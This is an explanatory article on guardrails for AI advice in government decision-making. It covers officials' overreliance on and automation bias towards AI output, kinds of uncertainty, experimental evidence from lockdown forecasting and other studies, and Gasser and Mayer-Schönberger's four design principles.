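# Guardrails for AI in Government Decision-Making: Proposals, Evidence and Limits

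## Government decisions, AI advice and the terms used here

Guardrails for AI in government decision-making are rules, norms, procedures and technical features that guide officials who work with AI output but leave the decision to them. The governance scholars Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger use the word in roughly this way. *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Officials have always taken advice from people and instruments that are sometimes wrong, but AI advice comes quickly and in bulk, often with no visible sign of how likely it is to be wrong.

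### Case decisions and policy decisions

A case decision concerns one person or organisation, such as when an official grants or refuses a disability benefit or a judge sets bail. A policy decision concerns a rule, a budget or a measure that affects many people at once, such as the mandatory lockdown the British government imposed on 23 March 2020.

Decisions on individual cases and policy decisions differ in how easily mistakes can be detected. A benefits office decides thousands of similar claims, and appeals or audits later expose some of its mistakes, so the office can estimate an error rate. A lockdown happens once, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The boundary between the two kinds of decision is not always sharp. An agency that sets the fraud score above which it will investigate a claimant makes a policy decision that settles many individual cases.

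AI advice takes three main forms. The first is a score or classification, which attaches a number or label to a case. Brazil's Alice system, for instance, checks public purchases for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

A forecast estimates what will happen, and a simulation estimates what would happen under different choices. *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* (2025), by the ethicist Max Tretter, describes a system by the researcher Vinayaka Gude that projected the Covid-19 pandemic over 210 days. The system estimated the effects of interventions on deaths, hospital capacity and the economy, and recommended when to impose and lift a lockdown. Such systems mostly stayed in research settings during the pandemic.

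The newest form is text from a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of writing to produce new text. Britain's Parlex searches and analyses what members of parliament have said, so that civil servants can prepare ministers and adjust a policy before it is announced. Text from a language model usually comes without a number that a reader could check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models can present invented content as fluently, and often as confidently, as fact.

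### How widely governments use AI

AI is now common in government offices but much less so in policymaking. The OECD found that 31 of 36 member countries (86%) used it in internal processes and 27 (75%) in public services. Only 13 (36%) used it to support policymaking, up slightly from 33% two years earlier, and 12 (33%) used it for oversight and accountability. The survey covers 2023 and 2024 and leaves out Germany and the United States, so it probably understates use at the end of 2026. It also counts countries rather than projects, so it cannot show how heavily any one ministry relies on AI.

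These figures are grouped by area of government rather than by form of advice, except those for generative AI, which includes language models. About 64% of the countries used generative AI for at least one purpose. Fifteen of the 36 used it to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 used it to draft policy documents or help draft them. A minister who reads such a summary is taking AI advice, even if no one classifies the summary as policymaking.

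US federal agencies list their own AI uses in an official inventory. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 3,611 for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. About half of them, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and common types included pattern recognition, predictive modelling, summarisation and chatbots. All three forms of advice are therefore in use, though the inventory is a rough measure because some offices are unsure what to report, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) warns.

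Brookings also counted 445 "high-impact" uses, about 12% of the total. The label applies where AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. Between 2024 and 2025, 32 uses lost their earlier risk label, more than half of them on the grounds that they were not the principal basis for a decision. This test is narrow, because an official may defer almost completely to a score that is formally only one of several inputs.

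### Reliance, automation bias and calibration

An official who relies on AI output that is correct has done the job properly, and probably faster. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, measured here as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting correct output, measured as the share of correct outputs that people reject.

Suppose a system sorts 1,000 benefit claims into eligible and ineligible and gets 900 of them right. An official reviews them all, with this result:

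| | Output right (900) | Output wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Official accepts | 810 | 60 |
| Official rejects | 90 | 40 |

Her overreliance is 60% (60 of 100) and her underreliance is 10% (90 of 900). Because each claim has only two possible answers, she corrects an error whenever she rejects a wrong output. She makes 810 + 40 = 850 correct decisions, 50 fewer than if she had accepted every output unread.

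If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and *O* and *U* stand for overreliance and underreliance, the share of correct final decisions is *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*). Review improves on blind acceptance only when (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*) is greater than *pU*. In the example, the official's review helps only if her underreliance is below about 4.4%. With a system that is right 99% of the time, and the same overreliance, the limit falls to about 0.4%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Refusing income to a sick person may do far more harm than paying somebody who did not qualify. Still, a safeguard that merely makes officials more suspicious of the system's advice can leave the public worse off.

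Rejecting or delaying good advice can do harm in policy decisions too. The UK Covid Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) judged that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late". Modelling cited by the inquiry suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Officials were not overruling an AI system in this case, but the estimate gives an idea of how much harm delay can do.

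Overreliance is also different from trust. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. An official may accept an output from a system she distrusts because she is short of time, so surveys of trust are weak evidence about behaviour.

Even the behavioural measures vary. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten recorded people's own answers first and looked only at cases where person and machine disagreed, because someone who makes the same mistake as the AI may not have relied on it. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, often crowd workers, so there is considerable doubt about whether the findings apply to trained officials.

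How often AI advice appears to mislead people can depend heavily on which cases are counted. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. The 1.7% is a share of all the answers people initially had right, including those where the AI was also right, so it understates how often people were misled when the advice was wrong. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

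Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself, is one cause of overreliance. For example, an official might verify the income figures in 90 of 100 files when she works alone, but in only 30 of 100 once a system has scored them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

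Advice is calibrated if the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 500 claims that a calibrated system labels "eligible" with 80% confidence, about 400 should turn out to be eligible. Calibration alone does not make advice useful. If 70% of all claimants are eligible, a system that gives every claimant a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help distinguish eligible claimants from ineligible ones. Because calibration concerns frequencies, checking it requires many comparable cases, which a benefits agency has but a cabinet deciding on a single lockdown mostly lacks.

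### What officials can be uncertain about

Since the economist Frank Knight's work of 1921, decision theorists have distinguished risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where she does not. Officials are often unsure of more than the probabilities. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996) lists four things that may be unclear: which options exist, what their consequences will be, whether to rely on information from others such as experts, and which values apply. An AI forecast is meant to reduce doubt about consequences, but it adds doubt about information, because the official must also judge how reliable the AI is.

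In *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* (2018), Art Dewulf and Robbert Biesbroek sort uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge, which research can in principle reduce. Ontological uncertainty is inherent unpredictability in the world, which by definition research cannot remove. Ambiguity arises when people hold conflicting views of what the problem is. More information is unlikely to settle such a conflict, so Dewulf and Biesbroek suggest methods that help people reach a shared understanding. Each type can concern the substance of an issue, the actions of other actors, or the rules under which everyone decides, which makes nine combinations.

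A government considering a lockdown in March 2020 faced all three sources at once. The clearest gap in knowledge was the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden* (2026) recounts that modelling from Imperial College London put the rate at 0.8% for the United States and projected two million deaths over two years if nothing changed. Rival estimates of 0.2% or less, drawn from unrepresentative samples, supported projections of no more than 40,000 deaths. Data could narrow this dispute. Antibody surveys, which show how many people have had the infection, were lacking in the first weeks but later let researchers check the models.

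Forecasts of the early British outbreak would have been uncertain even with better data, because chance affects how a virus spreads. *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty* reconstructs the outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected person passes the virus to a random number of others. Many infect nobody, and a few infect a large number. Two simulated epidemics with identical settings can therefore differ widely, especially while case numbers are small. Even a modeller who knew every setting exactly would have to give a range for the number of deaths by mid-March.

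Human behaviour made prediction harder still. *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science* explains that early models had to assume how the public and governments would respond, which can make their longer forecasts inaccurate. In Belgium, predictions of hospital admissions informed the timing of restrictions, which then brought admissions below the level predicted for a scenario without restrictions. A forecast that prompts action may therefore look wrong afterwards, even if it was sound on its own assumptions.

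Besides making predictions about the lockdown, ministers had to decide which options to consider, from closed borders to a mixture of milder measures, and how much lost schooling or income they would accept to prevent a death. An antibody survey has no bearing on that last choice. Data on learning losses would clarify how much pupils stood to lose, but people who agreed on every figure could still disagree about whether that loss was acceptable. An AI system that recommends a date for lifting a lockdown must already have some answer to this question built in, even if only because its designers chose which outcomes to count.

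Analysts call the combination of these difficulties deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. A model's estimate that an outcome is 80% likely then depends on the model being right, and people disagree partly about whether it is. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that decisions on whether and how to bring AI into public services also involve deep uncertainty, and that officials should not expect time or new information to resolve them.

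Most case decisions are less open than this, but an official with an incomplete file and a long queue also has to act before she knows enough. In both settings, an AI answer can stand in for the missing knowledge, and Tretter warns that this may create false certainty. Which safeguards stop an official from treating an uncertain output as certain?

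## How uncertainty leads officials to rely too much on AI

Tretter describes false certainty as one step in a longer process that begins when a leader must act and ends when the leader no longer controls the decision. Experiments provide evidence on some of these steps, but their results conflict.

### From a hard decision to a loss of control

Political leaders often have to act without knowing what will follow. In *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, Tretter attributes this to the structure of modern societies. Health care, schools, the economy and the law each work by their own rules but affect one another, so a measure aimed at one also affects the others. They also change quickly, and knowledge about them soon goes out of date. Tretter defines uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that makes deciding harder, and he assumes that the person is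 aware of this lack. A minister who does not realise that she lacks knowledge is ignorant rather than uncertain, and has no particular reason to look for help.

AI systems offer leaders help with uncertain decisions by analysing more data than a team of advisers could, simulating the options and sometimes recommending one. Tretter thinks this help is real. He defines certainty as having enough knowledge to predict consequences reasonably well, and he expects good forecasts to bring leaders closer to it. He would consider it irresponsible to give up such systems altogether.

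An AI system's pandemic forecast can fail because a more infectious variant appears, a vaccine arrives early, or the designers left out something important. Forecasts by human experts fail for the same reasons. Tretter argues that people lose sight of this uncertainty more easily when the forecast comes from AI, because AI systems have a reputation for reliability and the uncertainty is often not disclosed. Leaders may sometimes even choose to ignore it.

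Even a minister who accepts that the AI can be wrong may wonder whether anyone could do better. If she rejects its recommendation and fails, she can expect people to shame her for thinking she knew better. Other options then begin to look too risky to consider, and the AI's recommendation starts to seem like the only choice.

Tretter sees two dangers for democracy when politicians rely on AI. If experts and expert systems decide what to do, the public is left only to approve it. Accountability also becomes harder to trace, because voters delegate power to politicians, who then delegate part of it to an algorithm. Voters cannot easily tell whether a minister examined a recommendation or merely passed it on. Ministers' control may also weaken, even if they keep the formal right to decide. Tretter quotes the philosopher John Zerilli, who expects officials to leave control with the algorithm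 out of habit and convenience.

Bias, the other challenge Tretter lists, makes it more dangerous to overlook uncertainty, though it does not come from uncertainty itself. Gude's lockdown system, for example, did not factor in schooling or social justice, so it could have recommended a measure that greatly harmed both. Data from the pandemic also underrepresented marginalised communities, which had higher rates of infection and death. A minister who treats the output as certain has little reason to look for such gaps.

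Tretter's argument is conceptual, as he acknowledges. He draws on existing literature, reasoning about concepts and the example of the pandemic, and collects no data of his own. He makes a few preliminary suggestions, such as starting small, but leaves concrete guardrails to others.

The "only option" step in the argument need not involve a mistake. Suppose a system is wrong in 20% of cases, while the minister would be wrong in 40% on her own and cannot tell which of the system's answers are bad. Her best policy is to accept all of them. Her overreliance, the share of wrong outputs she accepts, is then 100%, even though she has not misjudged the system. A high rate of overreliance is therefore weak evidence for Tretter's chain. Better evidence would show that people become less able or less willing to reject bad advice as they become less certain.

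### What happens when questions get harder

Psychologists often measure how far people follow numerical advice by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official expects 40 families to need emergency housing next month. A system forecasts 60, and she raises her estimate to 55. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, 0.5 that she moved halfway to it, and 1 that she adopted it. The measure shows how much she relied on the forecast, but not whether she relied on it too much. Her weight of advice would be 0.75 whether 58 families needed housing, in which case she was right to raise her estimate so far, or only 42 did, in which case she was wrong.

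Three online experiments from 2021 used this measure with about 1,500 people. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw some advice, and guessed again. The advice was labeled as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. Each hard photograph showed a large crowd, and the easy version showed only a corner of the same picture.

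People relied more on algorithms when the pictures were hard. In the first experiment, where the advice was always correct, difficulty raised the weight people gave to the crowd's estimate by about 0.13 and to the algorithm's by about 0.17. The extra effect for algorithms was small but nearly the same in all three experiments, between 0.035 and 0.038. Most of the increase came from a general tendency to take more advice on hard questions, whoever gives it.

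The third experiment is more relevant to overreliance, because half of the advice gave twice the true number. Overall, people gave less weight to bad advice, and the reduction was slightly larger when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the crowd. They appear to have lost this caution when the task was hard. Going by the coding the researchers describe, people gave bad algorithmic advice about 0.15 less weight than good advice on easy pictures, but gave the two about the same weight on hard ones. This comes close to supporting Tretter's argument, since people who could not judge the answer for themselves also stopped noticing that the advice was poor. But the participants were paid online workers counting heads, and only a small bonus depended on the result.

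Uncertainty can also make people rely less on algorithms. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, report nine studies with 4,820 people, who were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the thing they were forecasting was less predictable. In some of the studies, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants chose between their own prediction and that of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. As uncertainty rose, they chose their own predictions more often, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

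Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. People therefore value a chance of being exactly right and care less about how far off they are when they miss.

A made-up example shows how this can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose we score how bad an error feels by taking its square root. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then has a badness score of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but an average badness score of only 1.5, so she prefers her own forecasts even though they are less accurate. People value exactly right forecasts most, and in an unpredictable setting the algorithm hardly ever makes one, but they may still hope to make one themselves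 by luck. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, likewise concludes that laypeople care more about being right than about keeping their average error small.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments may conflict largely because they counted different things as uncertainty. The people in a photograph of 3,000 are hard for a human to count, but there is a definite answer that a good algorithm could find. In the forecasting studies, part of the outcome was unpredictable even for the algorithm. The first case is roughly epistemic uncertainty, which research can reduce, and the second is roughly ontological uncertainty, which it cannot. Relying on an algorithm makes some sense when an answer exists and the algorithm is better at finding it. The algorithm's advantage is less obvious, even if real, when nobody can know the answer.

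The experiments also differed in what participants could rely on instead of the algorithm. In the photograph studies it was a crowd of strangers, and in the forecasting studies it was their own judgement. Six other experiments suggest that this difference matters. Laypeople generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but this preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

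Reliance may also depend on the form of the choice. Someone who adjusts an estimate can give the algorithm some weight, whereas someone who must pick one forecast has to accept or reject the algorithm's entirely. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecast, even slightly, and that how much they could change it made little difference. An official who can edit an AI's draft may therefore rely on it more than one who can only accept or refuse it, even if her edits are trivial.

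People's knowledge of the algorithm also varies. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* notes that participants in many of these studies received no information about how well the algorithm performed and had no chance to try the task first, so they had to rely on their general impression of algorithms. A caseworker who has used the same system for two years can judge it by its record, unless her office never tells her which of its scores turned out to be wrong.

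If the difference between hard and unpredictable questions explains most of the conflict, we would expect officials to rely on AI more in case decisions than in policy decisions. Whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit usually has an answer, even if it is hard to find in the file. The course of an epidemic under an untried policy is partly unpredictable, so by this reasoning ministers might be too ready to trust their own hunches. But participants in the forecasting studies always had a prediction of their own to prefer. A minister with no idea how many people will die under either option may not have one, in which case Tretter's worry about her would still apply. None of these experiments included people in that position.

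### How officials and professionals respond

The photograph and forecasting studies mostly used members of the public. Officials have training, colleagues and rules, and they answer for what they decide.

Two experiments tested for automation bias in a public-sector decision. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In both experiments, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This result does not rule out that people defer too much to both.

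The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background and found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. Dutch civil servants in a later, similar experiment showed neither selective adherence nor automation bias. That experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits, which may have made the participants unusually alert.

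*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which police officers in the Netherlands used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. The study concludes that officers do not follow AI blindly and could correct some of its errors. However, they are less likely to accept a recommendation that would correct a mistake of their own.

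This protection depends on officials having their own judgement. An officer who knows a neighbourhood can notice when a recommendation looks odd. An official facing an unfamiliar case has nothing firm to compare the advice with, so she either follows it or relies on something weaker, such as a stereotype. This is an inference from the police and teacher experiments, which did not vary how uncertain people were. If it is correct, uncertainty could lead officials to rely too much on AI even when they have no special faith in machines, because it removes their usual grounds for objecting.

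*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides a partial check. It compared 236 cadets training as army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

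When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets were less likely than members of the public to switch to it, with predicted chances of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and experience with AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, which was little better than a coin toss. But practice scores did not predict who followed bad advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for those scores. These results do not support the explanation that the public followed bad advice because they did not know the answer.

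Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways. The analysis of wrong advice also covers only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer. It leaves out the rounds that hid one of the identifying features, which most resemble the situation of an official who cannot verify the system's advice.

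Although the cadets resisted bad advice, they failed to follow correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of all the rounds analysed against 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they seem to include many rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. The number of rounds analysed is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that such rounds were not excluded.

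### Whether people notice the remaining doubt

The West Point study also suggests that some people overlook the remaining doubt about an adviser even when plainly warned about its reliability. Participants read either that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training or that both were still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested. The description had little effect on the young members of the public, although the effect was significant in the full survey of 9,000 people from which the researchers drew this group.

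Some evidence supports Tretter's suggestion that a good reputation hides the doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An official who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has learned that checking is usually a waste of time, so she is likely to miss the rare error. She may still do better overall with the accurate system, because it makes fewer errors.

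Pressure at work probably adds to overreliance. Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggest that complex tasks and lack of time may increase it, and a government in a crisis faces both. But none of this quite shows that officials lose sight of the uncertainty, as Tretter describes. A person who skips a check because she is busy may still know that the forecast is uncertain. To show that people have lost sight of it, researchers would have to ask them how likely they think the AI is to be wrong and compare their answers with how often it is wrong.

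All these experiments used a number, a label or a yes-or-no recommendation. Text from a language model also includes fluent reasons, and officials may treat it differently from a score.

### When following the AI is safer for the official

People tend to stay close to the first option they see, a bias known as anchoring. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, applies this idea to AI advice. If a planning system suggests a park, a commercial centre or apartments, the policymaker may favour whichever comes first. This would make the other options easier to overlook, but Van Rooy offers the case as an illustration and did not test it.

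Tretter's remark about shame suggests a stronger motive. An official might follow advice she believes is worse than her own judgement because she expects less blame if it goes wrong. The invented figures below illustrate how this works.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and the official in 15%. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she receives one unit of blame. If she overrides it and is wrong, she receives two, because the file shows that she ignored the right answer.

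| | Chance of error | Blame for an error | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Overrides the AI | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |

An official who wants to avoid blame follows the AI, and the public gets 20 errors in every 100 cases instead of 15. She already knows the system's error rate, so telling her more about it would not change her choice.

This simple version treats every decision she makes for herself as an override, but she and the AI often agree. Suppose each case has only two possible answers and that the official and the AI make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases they disagree about 29 times, and she is right in 17 of those. If she always follows the AI, these disagreements bring her 17 units of blame. If she always overrides it, her 12 mistakes bring her 24. More generally, when a wrong override brings twice as much blame as wrongly following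 the AI, overriding lowers her expected blame only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the AI is wrong. Uncertainty makes that threshold hard to reach. In an unfamiliar case she may be only 60% sure, so overriding would be the better decision for the public but would expose her to more blame.

It is less clear whether officials are blamed more for wrongly overriding a recommendation than for wrongly accepting one. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Accepting a recommendation may look like inaction and overriding it like action. But accepting can be an action too, as when an official follows a recommendation to stop someone's benefit. A wrong override can also be conspicuous. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat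 system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

Accountability can also have the opposite effect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research finding that social accountability reduces automation bias, and describes this as important for judges and others who are elected or highly visible. Both effects could be real. An official who has to explain how she reached a decision has a reason to check the AI's advice, while one who has to explain only her departures from it has a reason to comply. Which effect occurs would then depend on the rules of her office, particularly whether anyone asks her why she followed the advice.

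### Accountability and control

The last steps in the chain concern institutions as much as individuals, and the experimental evidence on them is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), survey respondents in Britain read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions handled either by humans or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge.

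Wuttke and colleagues suspect that early success with AI could lead a government to lose control. It would hand over more work, its own expertise would decline, and it could no longer easily take the work back. Tretter's chain ends similarly, except that officials lose confidence rather than skill. But the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues measured how citizens feel about control, not whether officials still have it. Records of how often officials override an AI are a better guide to that.

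The evidence is therefore strongest for the first steps of this argument. People rely more on advice when questions are hard, the increase is slightly larger when the advice comes from an algorithm, and they may become unable to recognise bad advice. This does not hold for every kind of uncertainty, since people often prefer their own forecasts when the outcome is unpredictable. There is partial evidence that people overlook the remaining doubt. Three other claims are still conjectures: that the recommendation comes to seem the only option, that fear of blame keeps officials from overriding it, and that governments lose control as a result. The blame motive is still plausible enough to matter for the design of safeguards. An on-screen warning might help an official who has forgotten that the AI can be wrong, but it would do little for one who knows this and follows the AI to avoid blame.

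## Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's principles for guardrails

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's *Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI* (2024) examines how influences such as rules and customs shape people's decisions. An official who follows an AI's advice because she wants to avoid blame, for example, is responding to the rules and customs of her office as much as to the AI. Tretter cites the book for the safeguards he does not develop himself. It covers human decisions in general, and only some of its examples come from government. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger consider their argument strongest for decisions that people make deliberately. Most decisions by ministers and judges are deliberate, but those of a caseworker with two minutes for each file may not be.

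### What counts as a guardrail

People make decisions using information and their own thinking, but society also pushes them towards some options. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger call these social influences guardrails. Guardrails shape what information a person receives, how she chooses among her options, and how firmly her choice binds her.

Many of the examples in the opening chapter concern information. Drug companies must disclose possible side effects, and insurance customers must tell the insurer about facts that affect the risk. American law limits what company executives may share and when. Elon Musk, for example, was fined after he tweeted in 2018 about taking Tesla private. Other guardrails, such as emergency checklists and the expectations that come with a job, guide how people choose. Consumer law affects how binding a choice is. In a call hosted by Janus Boye about the book, Mayer-Schönberger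 gave the example of air travellers, who can cancel within a day of booking and get a full refund.

A guardrail can be a law, a custom, a company's voluntary practice or a piece of software. Mayer-Schönberger described AI as only the latest in a long line of mechanisms that guide decisions. On this view, an AI forecast is a guardrail for a minister who reads it, and so is any rule about how she may use it.

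The metaphor comes from the rails along roads and on boats, which show people where the edge is but still let them climb over. They mark out a zone of desirable behaviour without pushing people towards a single right choice. Mayer-Schönberger contrasts them with a chip that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit, because the chip takes the decision away from the driver.

AI companies also use the word "guardrails" for rules that make a chatbot less likely to invent facts or produce offensive text. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson points out in her blog post *Guardrails* (2024) that the book is not about these rules, but she sees a resemblance because they nudge the model without guaranteeing the result.

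### The collision over Überlingen

The book opens with an accident that seems to show that people should obey machines. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with dozens of children on board and a Boeing 757 freighter were on converging paths at the same altitude near the German-Swiss border. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's captain, Alexander Gross, to descend, and the crew complied. Just afterwards, the planes' automatic collision warning systems instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. The controller did not know this and urgently repeated his order. Gross kept descending, the freighter's crew followed their system's instruction, and the planes collided above Überlingen, killing everyone on board both.

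Standard procedure now requires pilots to follow the collision warning immediately, even if a controller contradicts it. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger report this rule without criticising it, but they object to the broader lesson people might draw from the accident, that humans should follow machines to prevent disasters. Gross knew that one of his two instructions was bad but could not tell which, and his training had not made clear which to follow. They think the kind of decision a guardrail helps people make matters more than whether the guardrail is technical or social.

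They also worry about how getting used to obeying affects people. DeNoma's review *Guardrails* (2024) quotes their warning that we could "shed resilience and the capacity to adapt" by letting technology do the work. In the call with Boye, Mayer-Schönberger mentioned the crash of a Korean airliner whose pilots, he said, had unlearned how to land manually.

Another of their reasons is that AI learns from past decisions, including bad ones. Berkey's review *Guardrails* (2024) recounts the book's example of mortgage algorithms in the United States, where lenders were 80% more likely to turn down Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. If later systems also learn from decisions that AI has made, the bias can grow.

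Überlingen is an awkward opening for a book that cautions against single right answers, because a rule requiring one response would probably have saved both planes. But most government offices don't work under the same conditions as a cockpit. The two planes' warning systems coordinate, so they keep the planes apart only if both crews obey. The crews have seconds to act, and engineers can test the system on many similar encounters. A minister reading an epidemic forecast usually has at least a few days, and the forecast has little comparable record behind it. A benefits score does have such a record, but the official using it doesn't need anyone else to make a matching decision at the same moment. The lesson that still applies to government is that somebody should decide in advance, for each kind of system, what an official does when the AI and a human adviser disagree.

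### The four principles

The Berkman Klein Center's launch announcement for *Guardrails* mentions "four design principles" but does not name them. The title of chapter 6 gives three: guardrails should empower individuals, be socially anchored and encourage learning. The fourth is almost certainly self-restraint, the subject of chapter 7.

Empowering individuals means helping them make better decisions, so that neither a machine nor the community has to second-guess what is best for them. Fuxreiter (2024), in *Book review*, takes from the book that better decisions need more options. This is the opposite of the process Tretter fears, in which an AI's recommendation comes to look like the only choice.

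Guardrails are socially anchored when they come out of discussion in a society, especially a democratic one, and when people apply and enforce them in a social setting. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger use the creation of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, to show how formal rules and informal norms can reinforce each other. A socially anchored guardrail can still be a bad one. The same chapter begins with Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to the South Pole, in which social guardrails contributed to the bad decisions that led to the deaths of Scott and his companions.

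A guardrail should also help both the person who makes a decision and others learn from it. Mayer-Schönberger regards transparency as a precondition, since nobody can learn from a hidden failure.

Self-restraint applies mainly to those who design guardrails. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger borrow the historian of science Lorraine Daston's distinction between thick and thin rules. Thick rules cover many particular situations, as the Rule of St Benedict does for monks, while thin rules are short and leave out most of the context. Only thin rules can run as software, and Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger think digital technology has made people too fond of them. But a thick rulebook can grow until nobody understands it and everyone can find an exception. Designers therefore have to take some account of context without trying to cover every case.

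The chapter uses the term "guardrail" loosely enough to include restraint in a crisis. Its notes include the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Unlike at Überlingen, the danger in this case lay in trusting the machine.

### A minister with an AI forecast

The following application to government is extrapolated from the principles and is not in the book. Suppose an AI system forecasts that hospitals will admit 9,000 patients next month without restrictions and 5,000 with a lockdown, and recommends the lockdown.

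To empower the minister, her office would also give her forecasts for milder measures, the assumptions behind each number, and someone she could question about them. A formal right to refuse would not be enough. If her colleagues will punish her for wrongly overriding the system but not for wrongly agreeing with it, she has little freedom to refuse. The principle therefore also covers how her office assigns blame.

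Social anchoring concerns the value judgments built into the forecast. The system's recommendation depends on how many lost school days it treats as equal to one hospital admission. Under this principle, elected politicians would debate that figure openly rather than leave it to the supplier's default setting.

To learn from its forecasts, the office would have to keep each forecast, the minister's reasons and the result. If the minister imposes the lockdown and hospitals admit 6,500 people, the office knows that one forecast was 1,500 too low, perhaps because the model was poor or fewer people complied than it assumed. The office never finds out whether the figure of 9,000 was right. It therefore learns little from a single lockdown and would learn more from routine forecasts, such as weekly demand for beds.

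Self-restraint would mean that the government's lawyers and managers do not write a separate procedure for every kind of forecast. A short rule requiring ministers to record their reasons, whether they agree or disagree with the AI, might work better than a long manual.

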